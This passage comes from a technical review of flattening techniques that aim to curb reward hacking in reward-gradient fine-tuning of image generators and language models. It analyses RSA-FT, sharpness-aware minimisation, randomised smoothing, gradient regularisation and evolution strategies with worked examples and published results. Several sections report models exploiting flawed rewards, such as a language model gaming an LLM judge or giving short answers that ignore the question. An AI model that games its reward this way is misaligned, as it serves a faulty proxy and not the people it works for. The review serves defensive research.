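| Standard | 19.7 | 271 | 37.6% |
| Curvature penalty | 22.0 | 70 | 39.7% |
| Slope penalty | 8.9 | 89 | 61.1% |
| Both penalties | 9.9 | 25 | 63.4% |

All four had about 77% accuracy on unaltered images. Cutting normalised curvature by three quarters without reducing the slope raised accuracy under attack by only two percentage points, while cutting the slope by more than half raised it by over twenty. At this distance, most of the vulnerability seems to come from the slope, which flattening a fixed network cannot remove.

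Retraining a classifier on adversarial images can flatten its loss landscape. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018) show in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* that this makes the classifier much more linear. Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024) found in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* that it also reduced the average slope of an ImageNet classifier's loss from 28.7 to 0.31.

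Yet a network can be nearly linear for an attacker's purposes while its gradient changes a lot over tiny distances. The ripple, for example, hardly affects the score but dominates the slope. Srinivas and colleagues show that, to a first approximation, the relative change in the gradient is at most the distance moved times the normalised curvature. For a step of 0.01, this limit is 2.7 for their standard network, so the gradient could change by more than its own length. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues measured an average normalised curvature of about 10,000 for an ordinary ImageNet transformer and about 2 for robustly trained ones. For the same step, the limits are about 100 and 0.02.

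These figures may not apply to image rewards. They measure curvature in the most curved direction, which may not be the direction of g, and the values behind the ImageNet average vary enormously between images. They also describe a classifier's loss, and the softmax function adds curvature to that loss. With two classes, if the difference between the raw scores is exactly linear with slope s, the loss has a normalised curvature of ps, where p is the probability given to the correct class. A confident linear classifier with s = 271 would therefore match the figure for the standard network. HPSv2's score has no softmax step, so its normalised curvature could be much lower.

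RSA-FT already computes the gradient before and after the step. Kim and Sim do not report the angle between these two gradients, but recording it during training would take almost no extra computation and would show whether flattening changes the gradient's direction at all.

### Three ways to flatten the ripple

The ripple function, r(x) = −½(x − 1)² + 0.01 sin(500x), shows what flattening does when the gradient changes quickly. Its slope at x = 0 is 6. The quadratic term, which represents true preference, contributes 1 and the sine term contributes 5, so an ideal flattening would leave a slope of 1.

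| Flattening | Slope at x = 0 |
|---|---|
| None | 6.0 |
| One step, ρ = 0.001 | 5.4 |
| One step, ρ = 0.006 | −3.9 |
| One step, ρ = 0.01 | 2.4 |
| One step, ρ = 0.1 | 5.9 |
| Exact worst case, ρ = 0.01 | 0 |
| Gaussian averaging, σ = 0.01 | 1.0 |

One step with ρ = 0.01 moves from x = 0 to x = −0.01, where the slope is 1.01 + 5 cos(−5), or about 2.4. This improvement depends on where in the ripple the step lands, and with ρ = 0.006 the slope has the wrong sign. Over many starting points, the ripple's contribution to the slope is typically about 3.5 in size, both before and after the step. The approximation g − ρHĝ also fails here, because the step covers four fifths of a full ripple. The curvature at x = 0 is only −1, so the approximation gives a slope of 6.01.

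A long step can still help measure steepness. *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness* (2019) describes penalising a classifier's slope by comparing the loss at two points a short distance apart. This comparison only approximates the slope, but the error helps make the classifier robust because the comparison also reflects how the loss changes between the two points. In the ripple example, however, the single step gives a drop of only 0.0005, while the largest drop within the radius is 0.0133.

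The exact worst case is that largest drop, which occurs in a trough at x = −0.0035. If x moves slightly, the same trough is still the lowest point within reach, so the flattened score doesn't change and its slope is zero. Over a longer distance, the flattened score looks like a staircase, level from x = −0.0027 to 0.0065, then climbing by about 0.0125 until x = 0.0099, where the next level stretch begins. On average the staircase rises as fast as the hill, so it would be good for comparing images that are far apart, but gradient ascent could not move from x = 0.

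Gaussian averaging replaces the score with its average over normally distributed changes to x. As in the earlier policy-gradient example, a standard deviation of 0.01 removes almost all of the ripple's slope but leaves the slope of the hill. The ripple's peaks and troughs cancel in the average, and no single trough determines the result.

### What averaging over noise guarantees and costs

Kim and Sim name randomised smoothing, which averages over noise in this way, as an inspiration for their method. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, use it to make classifiers provably stable. Their smoothed classifier returns whichever class the original chooses most often when every pixel value receives Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. Suppose the original chooses the top class with probability at least p_A, and any other class with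 probability at most p_B. The smoothed classifier then returns the same class for every image within a Euclidean distance of

R = (σ/2) · [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)],

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.25, p_A = 97.7% and p_B = 2.3%, the two inverse values are about 2 and −2, and R is 0.5. Cohen and colleagues prove that these probabilities alone cannot guarantee any larger radius. On ImageNet, their classifier was both correct and certified to this distance for 49% of images.

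The certificate applies to the chosen class, whether or not that class is correct. For a reward, the closest equivalent is a limit on the slope. If all scores lie within a range of width B, Gaussian averaging keeps the slope below B/(σ√(2π)). With B = 1 and σ = 0.01, the limit is about 40, which doesn't constrain a reward whose slope is already 3. Averaging also leaves a linear reward unchanged, because opposite perturbations change the score by opposite amounts, which cancel. Cohen and colleagues likewise show that smoothing a linear classifier gives back the same classifier.

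Randomised smoothing's guarantee holds for any classifier, and Kim and Sim describe the method as working without retraining. But Cohen and colleagues trained their classifier on noisy images, because a network trained only on clean images may misclassify noisy ones. A reward model trained on clean images could similarly give misleading scores to noisy ones.

Kim and Sim acknowledge that Gaussian averaging might be more robust, but they chose a single step for efficiency. To certify a prediction, Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies of each image, which took 110 seconds per ImageNet image. A prediction without a certificate needed only 100 copies and 0.15 seconds. Kim and Sim's runs on Stable Diffusion 1.5 use 2,500 updates of 32 images, or 80,000 images in all. Their image step needs two reward gradients per image, or 160,000 in total, while averaging over 100 copies would need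 8 million and averaging over 100,000 copies would need 8 billion.

But fine-tuning doesn't need a certificate or an accurate average for each image. The gradient at one noisy copy equals the gradient of the averaged reward plus a random error with mean zero. Using one copy per image would require one reward gradient instead of the two that RSA-FT needs, and the errors would partly cancel over successive updates. In the ripple example, the slope at a single copy is typically off by 3.5, while the average over 1,250 copies is off by only 0.1. With a batch of 32, training would use 1,250 copies in about 40 updates, although the images change in the meantime. Efficiency is therefore a weak reason to prefer the worst-case step.

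However, using 0.01 for both methods favours averaging. The two perturbations are similar in size in one dimension, but in an image σ applies to each colour value separately. At 512 by 512 pixels, noise with σ = 0.01 has a total length of about 8.9, nearly 900 times that of a step with ρ = 0.01. Reducing the noise to a total length of 0.01 would require a σ of about 0.00001, and averaging would then leave a ripple of this width almost unchanged.

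### What a radius of 0.01 means in pixels

Kim and Sim call the distance Euclidean, and their formula divides the gradient by its norm, so ρ is most naturally read as the length of the change to the whole image. On that reading, as calculated earlier, the typical change per colour value at 512 by 512 is about 0.00001. That is 1/350 of a grey level if pixel values run from 0 to 1, or 1/700 if they run from −1 to 1. No single value can change by more than 2.55 grey levels, and it changes that much only if the whole step falls on it.

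Simon-Gabriel and colleagues point out that a Euclidean radius must grow with the square root of the number of values in the image to keep the change per value the same. Changing every value by one grey level gives a perturbation of length 3.5 at 512 by 512 and 7.0 at 1024 by 1024. Kim and Sim use a radius of 0.01 at both sizes.

The paper doesn't link to any code, and the code could use a different scale. If 0.01 were the typical change to each value, the step would be 2.55 grey levels, within the usual range for research on adversarial examples. If the code instead divided by the norm of the gradient over a whole batch of 32 images, the typical change would be 5.7 times smaller than 1/350 of a grey level.

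Rounding may remove changes this small. The AlignProp trainer described in Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* uses 16-bit floating-point numbers (fp16) for part of the computation by default. Neighbouring fp16 numbers between 0.5 and 1 are about 0.0005 apart, so a change of 0.00001 to a value in that range is normally lost. Kim and Sim don't state their precision. If their program rounded images to fp16 on a scale from 0 to 1 before scoring them, most colour values would be the same before and after the step.

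Kim and Sim report that the image step improves results even without the weight step, and whether flattening can explain this depends on the size of ρ. If 0.01 is the length over the whole image, the step can matter only if the reward's gradient changes substantially within 1/350 of a grey level. That is possible if HPSv2 is as curved as some classifiers, but then the single step replaces one unreliable gradient with another from nearby, as in the ripple example. If the gradient barely changes over that distance, flattening cannot explain the improvement, and differences between training runs are a more likely cause.

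One of Kim and Sim's tests is hard to explain if the improvement comes from a small, smooth correction to the gradient. The correction ρHĝ is ten times smaller at ρ = 0.001 than at 0.01, but on Stable Diffusion 3 the smaller radius raised PickScore by 0.06 and the larger by 0.07. Repeating the runs with several random seeds, and with a random step of the same length as a control, would show whether the direction of the step matters.

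## Flattening the reward by perturbing the generator's weights

The other half of RSA-FT perturbs the generator's weights instead of the image. Kim and Sim take the procedure, sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), from research on classifiers. Foret, Kleiner and colleagues proposed it in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization* (2020) to find weights whose whole neighbourhood has a low loss, because a network may do badly on new data if small changes to its weights raise the loss sharply.

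The gradient of the reward with respect to the generator's weights θ is h = Jᵀg. Each update first moves the weights a distance ρ_w in the direction that lowers the reward fastest, to θ − ρ_w h/‖h‖. It then regenerates the images from the same prompts and starting noise, computes the gradient at the shifted weights, and applies that gradient to the original weights θ.

Like the image step, this one treats the shift as a constant and so leaves out a second-order term. When Foret and colleagues restored that term, the results got worse. Their runs with SAM took twice as much computation per update, so they let the ordinary runs train for up to twice as many epochs. SAM still reduced the error of a wide residual network on CIFAR-100 from 18.8% to 16.5%.

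To first order, SAM on a reward maximises r − ρ_w‖h‖, just as the image step maximises r − ρ‖g‖. The effect on narrow peaks can be seen with a single weight whose displacement from the top of a peak is θ. The reward is r = −½κθ², where κ is the curvature, and the training step size is η = 0.01. If κ = 100, ordinary gradient ascent reaches the top in one update. With ρ_w = 0.01, SAM starting from θ = 0.01 first shifts the weight to 0.02, where the slope is −2. The update then uses this slope to move the weight from 0.01 to −0.01, and the next update moves it back. On a broad peak with κ = 1, the weight eventually oscillates by only about 0.00005 on either side of the top. SAM therefore cannot stay on a narrow peak that extends less than 0.01 from its top.

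Foret and colleagues motivate their method with a theorem that bounds a network's loss on new data by its worst loss near the trained weights, plus a term that grows with the size of the weights relative to ρ_w. A similar result for reward fine-tuning would mean that a generator with a high, flat score on the training prompts also scores high on new prompts. It would not show that images with a high learned reward r also have a high true preference r*.

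### The image changes that a weight step can make

Since a weight change ε moves the image by about Jε, SAM tests only image changes that the generator can make. In the earlier example, the gradient g had a component of 5 along fine pixel noise, which the generator can hardly produce (s = 0.01), and a component of 1 along a shift to warmer colours, which it produces easily (s = 1). An image step of length 0.01 moves the image by 0.0098 along the noise and 0.0020 along the colour shift, so it mostly tests a pattern that training can hardly add. A weight step of the same length moves the image by 0.000005 along the noise and 0.01 along the colour shift, so it tests almost only the change that training is about to make.

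A weight step may also change the image much more than an image step of the same length. If a weight change of length one could move the image by 500, a weight step of 0.01 would move it by 5, or about 1.4 grey levels per colour value at 512 by 512. An image step of 0.01 moves each value by about 1/350 of a grey level. SAM already generates the images before and after the weight step, so recording the distance between them would take almost no extra work and would show how large an image change the test covers.

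If a reward is linear in the pixels, H = 0 and the image step leaves the gradient unchanged. The weight step still changes it, because J depends on θ. SAM favours weights at which Jᵀg has a small norm, so small weight changes add less of the rewarded pattern. But SAM doesn't reduce the reward for the pattern itself. In the example with gradient entries of 0.0001, the invisible texture still adds 0.31 to the score of any image that contains it.

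All images in a batch normally share one ε, which follows their average gradient, so a quirk in one picture's score has little influence on the test. This drawback is limited because the training update is also shared and mainly exploits errors that many pictures have in common. Foret and colleagues found that SAM works better when each processor computes its own perturbation from its part of the batch.

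The main drawback of perturbing the weights is the extra computation. Perturbing the image repeats only the pass through the reward model, but perturbing the weights requires running the generator again. With a 50-step sampler, each update needs 100 denoising steps instead of 50, plus a second backward pass.

### How far SAM resembles adversarial training

Zhang, He and colleagues (2024), in *On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training*, argue that perturbing weights can partly replace perturbing inputs. Adversarial training alters each training image to raise the classifier's loss, then trains on the altered image. In a linear layer with output z = Wx, changing the input by δ changes z by Wδ, and changing the weights by ΔW changes z by ΔW·x. The later layers receive only z, so a network that tolerates one kind of change should also tolerate the other.

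For a single input, the match can be exact, because ΔW = Wδxᵀ/‖x‖² has the same effect on z as δ. The match fails for a batch because adversarial training chooses a separate δ for each image, while SAM must use the same ΔW for all of them. A ΔW that reproduces the effect of the worst δ for one image has a different effect on the next.

Zhang and colleagues also analyse a two-class problem with one reliable feature and many weak ones. The reliable feature equals the label (+1 or −1) with probability p, and each weak feature has a mean equal to the label times a and a standard deviation of 1. They measure how heavily a linear classifier weights the reliable feature relative to all the weak ones together. Adversarial training with input changes of up to e multiplies this ratio by a/(a − e), while SAM with weight changes of up to e multiplies it by about 1 + 2e²/3. With a = 0.1 and e = 0.05,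 adversarial training doubles the ratio and SAM raises it by 0.17%. Comparing the two at equal e isn't fair, because input changes and weight changes have different units, but SAM's effect does shrink much faster as e decreases.

Their experiments show a similar gap. They attacked a small residual network with AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, and allowed changes of Euclidean length 32/255, or about 0.125:

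| Training | CIFAR-10, unaltered | CIFAR-10, attacked | CIFAR-100, unaltered | CIFAR-100, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (SGD) | 94.5% | 31.7% | 76.5% | 11.4% |
| SAM, radius 0.4 | 94.7% | 51.8% | 78.7% | 25.4% |
| Adversarial | 89.2% | 84.8% | 64.2% | 57.5% |

SAM made the classifier clearly more robust without reducing its accuracy on unaltered images. The paper's opening comparison for CIFAR-100 makes the gain look larger because its baseline is the Adam optimiser, which reached only 3.4% accuracy under attack. Adversarial training is still far more robust, even when it changes each colour value by at most 1/255. With that limit, it reached 58.6% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-100 and 72.1% on unaltered images.

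In these experiments, SAM makes the network whose weights it perturbs less sensitive. RSA-FT perturbs and trains the generator, and leaves HPSv2 exactly as steep as before. Only a modest part of the duality carries over. The generator and the reward model form one long network with the image as a middle layer, so a change to the generator's weights changes the reward model's input.

### Flat rewards and robust actions

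Lee and Yoon (2025) try to prove this connection in *Flat Reward in Policy Parameter Space Implies Robust Reinforcement Learning*. They study policies, which are networks that choose actions, such as the forces a simulated robot applies at its joints. For an image generator, the action would be the image.

They call a maximum E-flat if every weight change of length up to E leaves the expected total reward exactly the same, and some larger change lowers it. A policy is Δ-action robust if the expected reward also stays the same when disturbances of length up to Δ are added to its actions, and some larger disturbance lowers it. Their proposition is that an E-flat maximum gives a policy with a robust radius of

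Δ ≤ ‖J‖E + a term proportional to E²,

where J is the Jacobian of the average action with respect to the weights, and ‖J‖ is its largest singular value.

This inequality doesn't guarantee robustness, because it only bounds the robust radius from above, and a radius of zero would satisfy it. The first part of the proof correctly shows that a weight change ε shifts the average action by about Jε, which is no longer than ‖J‖E, and that the reward stays the same. The conclusion that every shift up to that length is harmless doesn't follow, because the proof covers only shifts of the form Jε.

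Suppose J has singular values of 10 and 0.1, and E = 0.01. The shifts Jε then fill an ellipse that extends 0.1 in one direction and 0.001 in the other. The largest circle inside it has a radius of 0.001, so flatness guarantees robustness only up to that distance, a hundredth of what the inequality suggests. Ackermann and colleagues' bound on sharp pairs builds on this proposition and has the same gap.

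A second gap arises in tasks with many steps. The definition of action robustness allows a different disturbance at every step, but one weight change shifts all the actions of an episode together. Even if J had no small singular values at any step, weight changes would not cover every combination of disturbances across steps.

The proof does establish that the reward is flat for any action change that a small weight change can produce. This may be enough for reward fine-tuning, since training can change the image only in these ways. But this holds only near the current weights, and J changes over thousands of updates.

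The experiments are more convincing than the proof. Lee and Yoon trained three simulated robots in the MuJoCo physics engine with PPO, a common policy-gradient method, and with PPO plus SAM. They then added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 to every action. These are the average total rewards:

| Robot | PPO | PPO, noisy actions | PPO with SAM | PPO with SAM, noisy actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
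| HalfCheetah | 4,758 | 1,469 | 6,523 | 4,949 |
| Hopper | 3,217 | 1,467 | 3,766 | 2,312 |
| Walker2d | 4,883 | 607 | 5,129 | 2,033 |

With SAM, the noise reduced HalfCheetah's reward by 24% instead of 69%. The benefit was even clearer when Walker2d's torso mass rose by a fifth. Its reward fell from 4,957 to 782 with PPO alone but stayed at about 5,200 with SAM.

SAM also made the reward flatter with respect to the weights. The largest Hessian eigenvalue fell from 15,193 to 276 for HalfCheetah and from 7,240 to 272 for Walker2d, but only from 131 to 81 for Hopper. In the Hopper tests, a radius of 0.01 worked best, while 0.001 and 0.005 helped little and 0.05 made training unstable.

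In these simulators the reward is the goal itself, so r and r* are the same and there is nothing to hack. Lee and Yoon's closest test of a faulty reward adds random noise to the reward during training. The noise lowered HalfCheetah's final result by 1,132 with PPO and by 540 with SAM. But this noise averages to zero, while reward hacking exploits errors that are consistently in the same direction.

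### Penalising the gradient in language models

Ackermann and colleagues did test weight-space flattening on rewards that can be hacked. Their method, gradient regularisation, subtracts a multiple of the squared gradient length from the reward:

average reward − (γ/2)‖h‖²,

where h is now the gradient of the average reward with respect to the language model's weights and γ sets the strength of the penalty. The exact gradient of the penalty contains second derivatives, so they estimate it from two ordinary gradients. They compute h₁ at the current weights θ, move to θ − τh₁ with a small factor τ, and compute h₂ there. Their pseudocode then updates the weights with

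h₁ + (γ/τ)(h₂ − h₁).

In the maths experiments, γ and τ are both 0.001. The two h₁ terms then cancel, leaving only h₂, so the update is the same as SAM's except that the size of the shift is proportional to the gradient instead of fixed. For the 3-billion-parameter model below, γ is 0.003 and the update becomes 3h₂ − 2h₁, which goes beyond h₂ in the direction in which the gradient changed.

At the top of a peak, where the gradient vanishes, SAM still takes a full step of length ρ_w, but the shift in gradient regularisation shrinks to zero. On the narrow peak from before, with κ = 100 and η = 0.01, a penalty of γ = 0.001 lets the weight settle at the top. With γ = 0.03, each update moves the weight to the opposite side of the top and three times as far away, so it leaves the peak. The broad peak with κ = 1 remains stable with either penalty.

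For language models, computing the second gradient adds very little time. On eight GPUs, generating the answers for one update took 7.4 seconds, and the update itself took 150 milliseconds instead of 60. The added time is small because Ackermann and colleagues reuse the same answers for both gradients. Strictly, h₂ requires new answers from the shifted model, but they found no need for a correction. Reward-gradient fine-tuning can't reuse its images this way, because its gradient passes through the image and the shifted weights produce a different image.

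The usual defence against reward hacking in language models is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty, which keeps the model's output probabilities close to their starting values. The model's outputs then stay close to those the reward was trained on, but this limits what the model can learn. Ackermann and colleagues compared the two approaches on AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, and on GSM8K, the school maths problems from their earlier experiment with a language model as judge. On AlpacaFarm, GPT-4.1-Nano labelled the preference data and judged the final answers against reference answers. On GSM8K, the judge had 1.5 billion parameters, and the table gives the true accuracy.

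| Training | AlpacaFarm wins, 0.5B | AlpacaFarm wins, 1.5B | AlpacaFarm wins, 3B | GSM8K accuracy, 0.5B | GSM8K accuracy, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No regularisation | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularisation | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

Gradient regularisation performed best in all five settings. The difference was most striking for the larger model on GSM8K, which lost nearly all its ability without regularisation and reached 67.8% with it. When Ackermann and colleagues repeated the whole AlpacaFarm procedure for the 1.5B model with new reward models, the advantage over the KL penalty was largest where the reward model was least accurate, as we would expect if the method reduces reward hacking.

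The comparison on GSM8K is uneven. Ackermann and colleagues tuned the strength of both penalties on AlpacaFarm but reused earlier values for GSM8K's maths problems. On GSM8K, they also tried two learning rates for gradient regularisation and for training without a penalty, but reported no such search for the KL penalty.

Gradient regularisation also helped when the reward was hard to exploit. On GSM8K, with a program checking the answers, it raised accuracy from 52.1% to 56.2% for the smaller model and from 72.9% to 75.7% for the larger one. So part of its benefit is unrelated to errors in the reward. But the gains were much bigger with a model as judge, which is hard to explain unless gradient regularisation also reduced reward hacking.

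A better reward improved results in those same runs. The smaller model reached 52.1% with the program's checks and no regularisation, compared with 41.0% with the flawed judge and gradient regularisation. A stronger judge also helped. Training with the 1.5B judge and gradient regularisation took 84 minutes and performed about as well as training with a 4B judge and no regularisation, which took 88 minutes.

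Ackermann and colleagues see a weaker form of the same effect in reference resets, which periodically replace the KL penalty's reference model with the current model. On summaries of Reddit posts, resets raised the win rate of Pythia 1B from 62.2% to 78.1%. Neither a weaker KL penalty nor one that weakened during training achieved this. Ackermann and colleagues attribute the gain to long training between resets, which tends to lead to flatter regions. On AlpacaFarm the benefit mostly vanished, and the 3B model did worse with resets (49.2%) than with a fixed KL penalty (52.8%).

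### Keeping a variety of correct answers

Fine-tuning can reduce variety even when the reward is right. In *Flat-RLVR*, Kim and colleagues address this problem by applying SAM to language models. A program checks each final answer, so the models have little opportunity to hack the reward, but ordinary training concentrates on a few solution paths and neglects other correct ones. Two measures capture the trade-off between accuracy and variety: Pass@1, the chance that a single attempt solves a problem, and Pass@256, the share of problems the model solves at least once in 256 attempts.

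Kim and colleagues used a SAM step in every tenth update and combined it with three policy-gradient methods, GRPO, DAPO and CISPO. These are the averages over five sets of competition maths problems:

| Model and method | Pass@1, without and with SAM | Pass@256, without and with SAM |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, GRPO | 15.6%, 15.2% | 64.8%, 67.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, DAPO | 16.3%, 16.3% | 65.2%, 68.6% |
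| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, CISPO | 15.7%, 15.6% | 65.5%, 68.5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, GRPO | 6.5%, 6.5% | 48.4%, 50.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, DAPO | 6.7%, 6.4% | 47.9%, 49.1% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, CISPO | 6.7%, 6.6% | 47.4%, 48.7% |

Pass@256 rose in all six comparisons, by 1.2 to 3.4 points. With three runs per method, the confidence intervals mostly overlap, so the consistent direction is better evidence than any single result. The share of problems that the Qwen model could solve before training but not afterwards was also lower, at 2.8% with GRPO plus SAM compared with 6.3% with GRPO alone.

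Any method that slows training would preserve some variety, so that benefit has to be weighed against the loss in Pass@1. A test on short programming tasks allows a rough check. GRPO raised Pass@1 from 42.3% to 56.7% and lowered Pass@256 from 91.5% to 85.6%. With SAM, Pass@1 rose to 54.5% and Pass@256 fell to 89.6%. SAM thus reduced the gain in Pass@1 by 15% and the loss in Pass@256 by 68%. If both scores had changed proportionally during GRPO training, stopping when Pass@1 reached 54.5% would have reduced the loss in Pass@256 by only 15%.

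Plain SAM did not achieve this. In a separate series of runs with GRPO and the Qwen model, adding only SAM steps raised Pass@256 from 63.1% to 64.6% but lowered Pass@1 from 15.2% to 9.8%. Kim and colleagues recovered most of the lost Pass@1 by shrinking the radius over the course of training, shrinking it further when few answers are correct, and subtracting the mean from each row of the gradient. With all three changes, Pass@1 was 15.0% and Pass@256 was 67.5%. In a smaller test without the shrinking schedule, the reward fell to zero midway through training. Image fine-tuning with a fixed radius could have a similar problem.

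The theory behind the method adds little. Kim and colleagues prove that SAM widens the gap between the log-probabilities of a common correct answer and a rare one no more than ordinary training does, provided that SAM's correction outweighs the remaining error terms. To first order, that condition is the conclusion with its terms rearranged. Their measurements are more useful. They tracked a fixed set of correct answers during training and found that the gap stayed smaller with SAM.

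### Averaging the reward over random weights

Evolution strategies flatten the reward by averaging it over random weights, and they need no gradient. The program draws N random weight changes ε₁ to ε_N, runs the model with each of them, and rescales the N rewards to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. It then moves the weights by

(α/N)(R₁ε₁ + R₂ε₂ + … + R_Nε_N),

where R₁ to R_N are the rescaled rewards and α is a step size. If the changes are Gaussian, this update follows, on average, the slope of the expected reward over a cloud of nearby weights. Researchers have fine-tuned language models with billions of parameters in this way.

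Supporters argue that the method reduces reward hacking because a solution has to work across the whole range of perturbed weights. In one experiment that rewarded answers only for being short, reinforcement learning often produced short answers that ignored the question. Evolution strategies did so far less often.

Sceptics reply that with very little noise, the method only estimates the ordinary gradient of the reward. With more noise it favours broad peaks, but that prevents hacking only if hacked solutions sit on narrower peaks than legitimate ones, and there is no obvious reason why they should. In the experiment with short answers, for example, the reward for brevity gives every short answer a high score, so it is wrong over a wide region, and averaging over a small neighbourhood would hardly change that. The result may have another explanation, such as how far each method moves the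 model from its starting point.

Averaging can also fail on a narrow peak if the peak is tall. Suppose 999 out of 1,000 random changes get a reward of 1 and the other hits a flaw that gives a reward of 100. After rescaling, that change has a reward of about 31.6 and the others have −0.03. Together, the other 999 typically contribute only about a thirtieth as much to the update as that one change, so the next cloud lies closer to the flaw. Using the worst case instead of the average would ignore such a peak, because other weights nearby still get a reward of only 1.

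Researchers could test the disputed assumption directly by training some models that exploit a reward and others that satisfy it as intended. They would match the two groups by score, perturb the weights of both by the same amount, and compare how far the scores fall.

### Flatness of the denoising loss

Work on flat minima in diffusion models often concerns a surface other than the reward landscape. *Understanding Flatness in Generative Models* (Lee, Seo and colleagues, 2025), for example, studies the loss used to train a diffusion model to remove noise. This loss measures the error in the network's estimate and does not include a reward. At a flat minimum of this loss, small errors in the weights hardly affect denoising.

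Such a model can still have a steep reward. Suppose a generator works directly on pixels and predicts the clean image, and a small weight change adds a pattern with an amplitude of one grey level to every prediction. Near a minimum, this raises the mean squared error by only about 0.000015 per colour value. If the pattern is the invisible texture from the earlier example, the reward rises by 0.31.

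The two kinds of flatness are related through J. If weight changes hardly alter the generator's output, Jε is small, and the reward can change by at most about ‖g‖‖Jε‖. But a flat denoising loss limits only the size of the image change. It doesn't depend on g, so it limits patterns that the reward model scores highly no more than other patterns of the same size.

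## What flattening changed in image generators

Kim and Sim apply the image step and the weight step in the same update. Their full method, RSA-FT, maximises

E[ r(x(θ + ε) + δ) ],

where ε is the step of length ρ_w in the generator's weights that lowers the reward fastest, and δ is the corresponding step of length ρ in the image. Both radii are 0.01. To first order, training therefore raises r − ρ‖g‖ − ρ_w‖h‖, where g is the reward's gradient with respect to the image and h = Jᵀg is its gradient with respect to the weights. Each update works like this:

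1. The generator produces an image x, and the reward model scores it.
2. Backpropagation through the reward model gives g, and continuing through the generator gives h. The program sets δ = −ρĝ and ε = −ρ_w h/‖h‖.
3. With its weights shifted to θ + ε, the generator produces a new image from the same prompt and starting noise.
4. The program adds δ to the new image, and the reward model scores the result.
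5. A second backpropagation runs through both networks, and the optimiser applies the resulting gradient to the original weights θ.

RSA-FT needs two forward and two backward passes through each network, compared with one of each for ordinary reward-gradient fine-tuning. All the extra work comes from the weight step, because computing h already produces g.

The program computes δ for the image before the weight step and adds it to the image after the weight step, which avoids a third forward and backward pass through the reward model. But δ may no longer point downhill if the reward's gradient changes direction within a shorter distance than the weight step moves the image.

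### Results on Stable Diffusion 1.5

Kim and Sim added RSA-FT to DRaFT-LV, AlignProp, ReFL and DRTune, using HPSv2 as the training reward for all four. They used PickScore and ImageReward as checks, and tested on DrawBench and on HPD, the prompt set from HPSv2's own benchmark. The table gives the HPD results for each perturbation alone and for both together. Each cell lists HPSv2.1, PickScore and ImageReward, in that order. Before fine-tuning, the model scores 23.57 / 20.55 / −0.069.

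| Method | No perturbation | Image only | Weights only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRaFT-LV | 26.87 / 20.67 / 0.126 | 27.30 / 20.82 / 0.182 | 27.83 / 20.78 / 0.157 | 28.28 / 20.91 / 0.191 |
| AlignProp | 25.12 / 20.35 / 0.032 | 30.98 / 21.22 / 0.453 | 31.56 / 21.43 / 0.511 | 32.02 / 21.53 / 0.528 |
| ReFL | 34.95 / 21.96 / 0.794 | 35.67 / 22.01 / 0.868 | 35.77 / 22.01 / 0.882 | 35.81 / 22.13 / 0.932 |
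| DRTune | 34.93 / 21.91 / 0.842 | 35.09 / 21.83 / 0.878 | 34.81 / 21.83 / 0.853 | 35.57 / 21.92 / 0.903 |

With both perturbations, all three scores rose for all four methods. They also rose on DrawBench, where PickScore gained between 0.13 and 0.53.

With DRTune, each perturbation by itself lowered PickScore by 0.08, and the weight perturbation also lowered the training score, although Kim and Sim write that each one helps by itself on every measure. Combining the two isn't always best either. On Stable Diffusion 3 with DRTune, the weight perturbation alone scored 32.01 on HPSv2.1 and 22.48 on PickScore, compared with 31.86 and 22.41 for both together.

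Some of the published numbers are inconsistent. The main results table lists an ImageReward score of 1.452 on HPD for DRTune with RSA-FT, but the text and the ablation table list 0.903. The cause is probably a misplaced decimal point. The gain from 0.842 to 0.903 is 0.061, but the main table lists it as 0.61, and 0.842 + 0.61 is 1.452. The same table lists a gain of 0.63 for DRTune on DrawBench, where the score rose by 0.063, from 0.477 to 0.540. For ReFL with RSA-FT, ImageReward is 0.903 in the main table and 0.932 in the ablation. For AlignProp without RSA-FT, the main table lists an HPSv2.1 score of 24.93 and a PickScore of 20.21, both slightly below the ablation's figures. The version published at CVPR, a computer vision conference, still has the 1.452 score.

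### How much reward hacking there was to remove

Without RSA-FT, DRaFT-LV and AlignProp lowered only PickScore below its level for the untrained model. ImageReward rose for every method on both sets of prompts. Kim and Sim nevertheless write that these two methods show mild reward hacking, because HPSv2.1 rises while the other scores fall.

Even the falls in PickScore are mostly small. DRaFT-LV lowered it by 0.06 on DrawBench but raised it by 0.12 on HPD. In the main table, AlignProp lowered it by 0.04 on DrawBench and by 0.34 on HPD. The printed scores appear to be on the scale used in PickScore's Bradley–Terry training. If so, a fall of 0.06 implies that people would prefer the untrained model's picture about 51.5% of the time, and a fall of 0.34 implies 58%. ReFL and DRTune raised the HPSv2 training score much further, and both checks rose with it, so by these measures their larger gains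 did not come from reward hacking.

### Better optimisation as an alternative explanation

The largest change was in AlignProp's results. In the main table, RSA-FT raised AlignProp's HPSv2.1 score on HPD from 24.93 to 32.02. The untrained model scored 23.57, so AlignProp had learned very little without RSA-FT, gaining 1.4 points compared with 11.4 for ReFL. If a run's score comes from adversarial gradients, removing them should slow the rise in the training score. Here the training score rose much faster, which suggests that RSA-FT fixed an optimisation problem, though it may also have had other effects.

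Wu and colleagues had already found that the norm of the gradient with respect to the generator's adapters grew rapidly once backpropagation covered 15 or more denoising steps. AlignProp covers about 25 on average. When they blocked the gradient at the denoising network's input, AlignProp needed about half as many updates to reach a similar reward. The weight step might help in a similar way, because it penalises the length of Jᵀg, and J is the factor that explodes.

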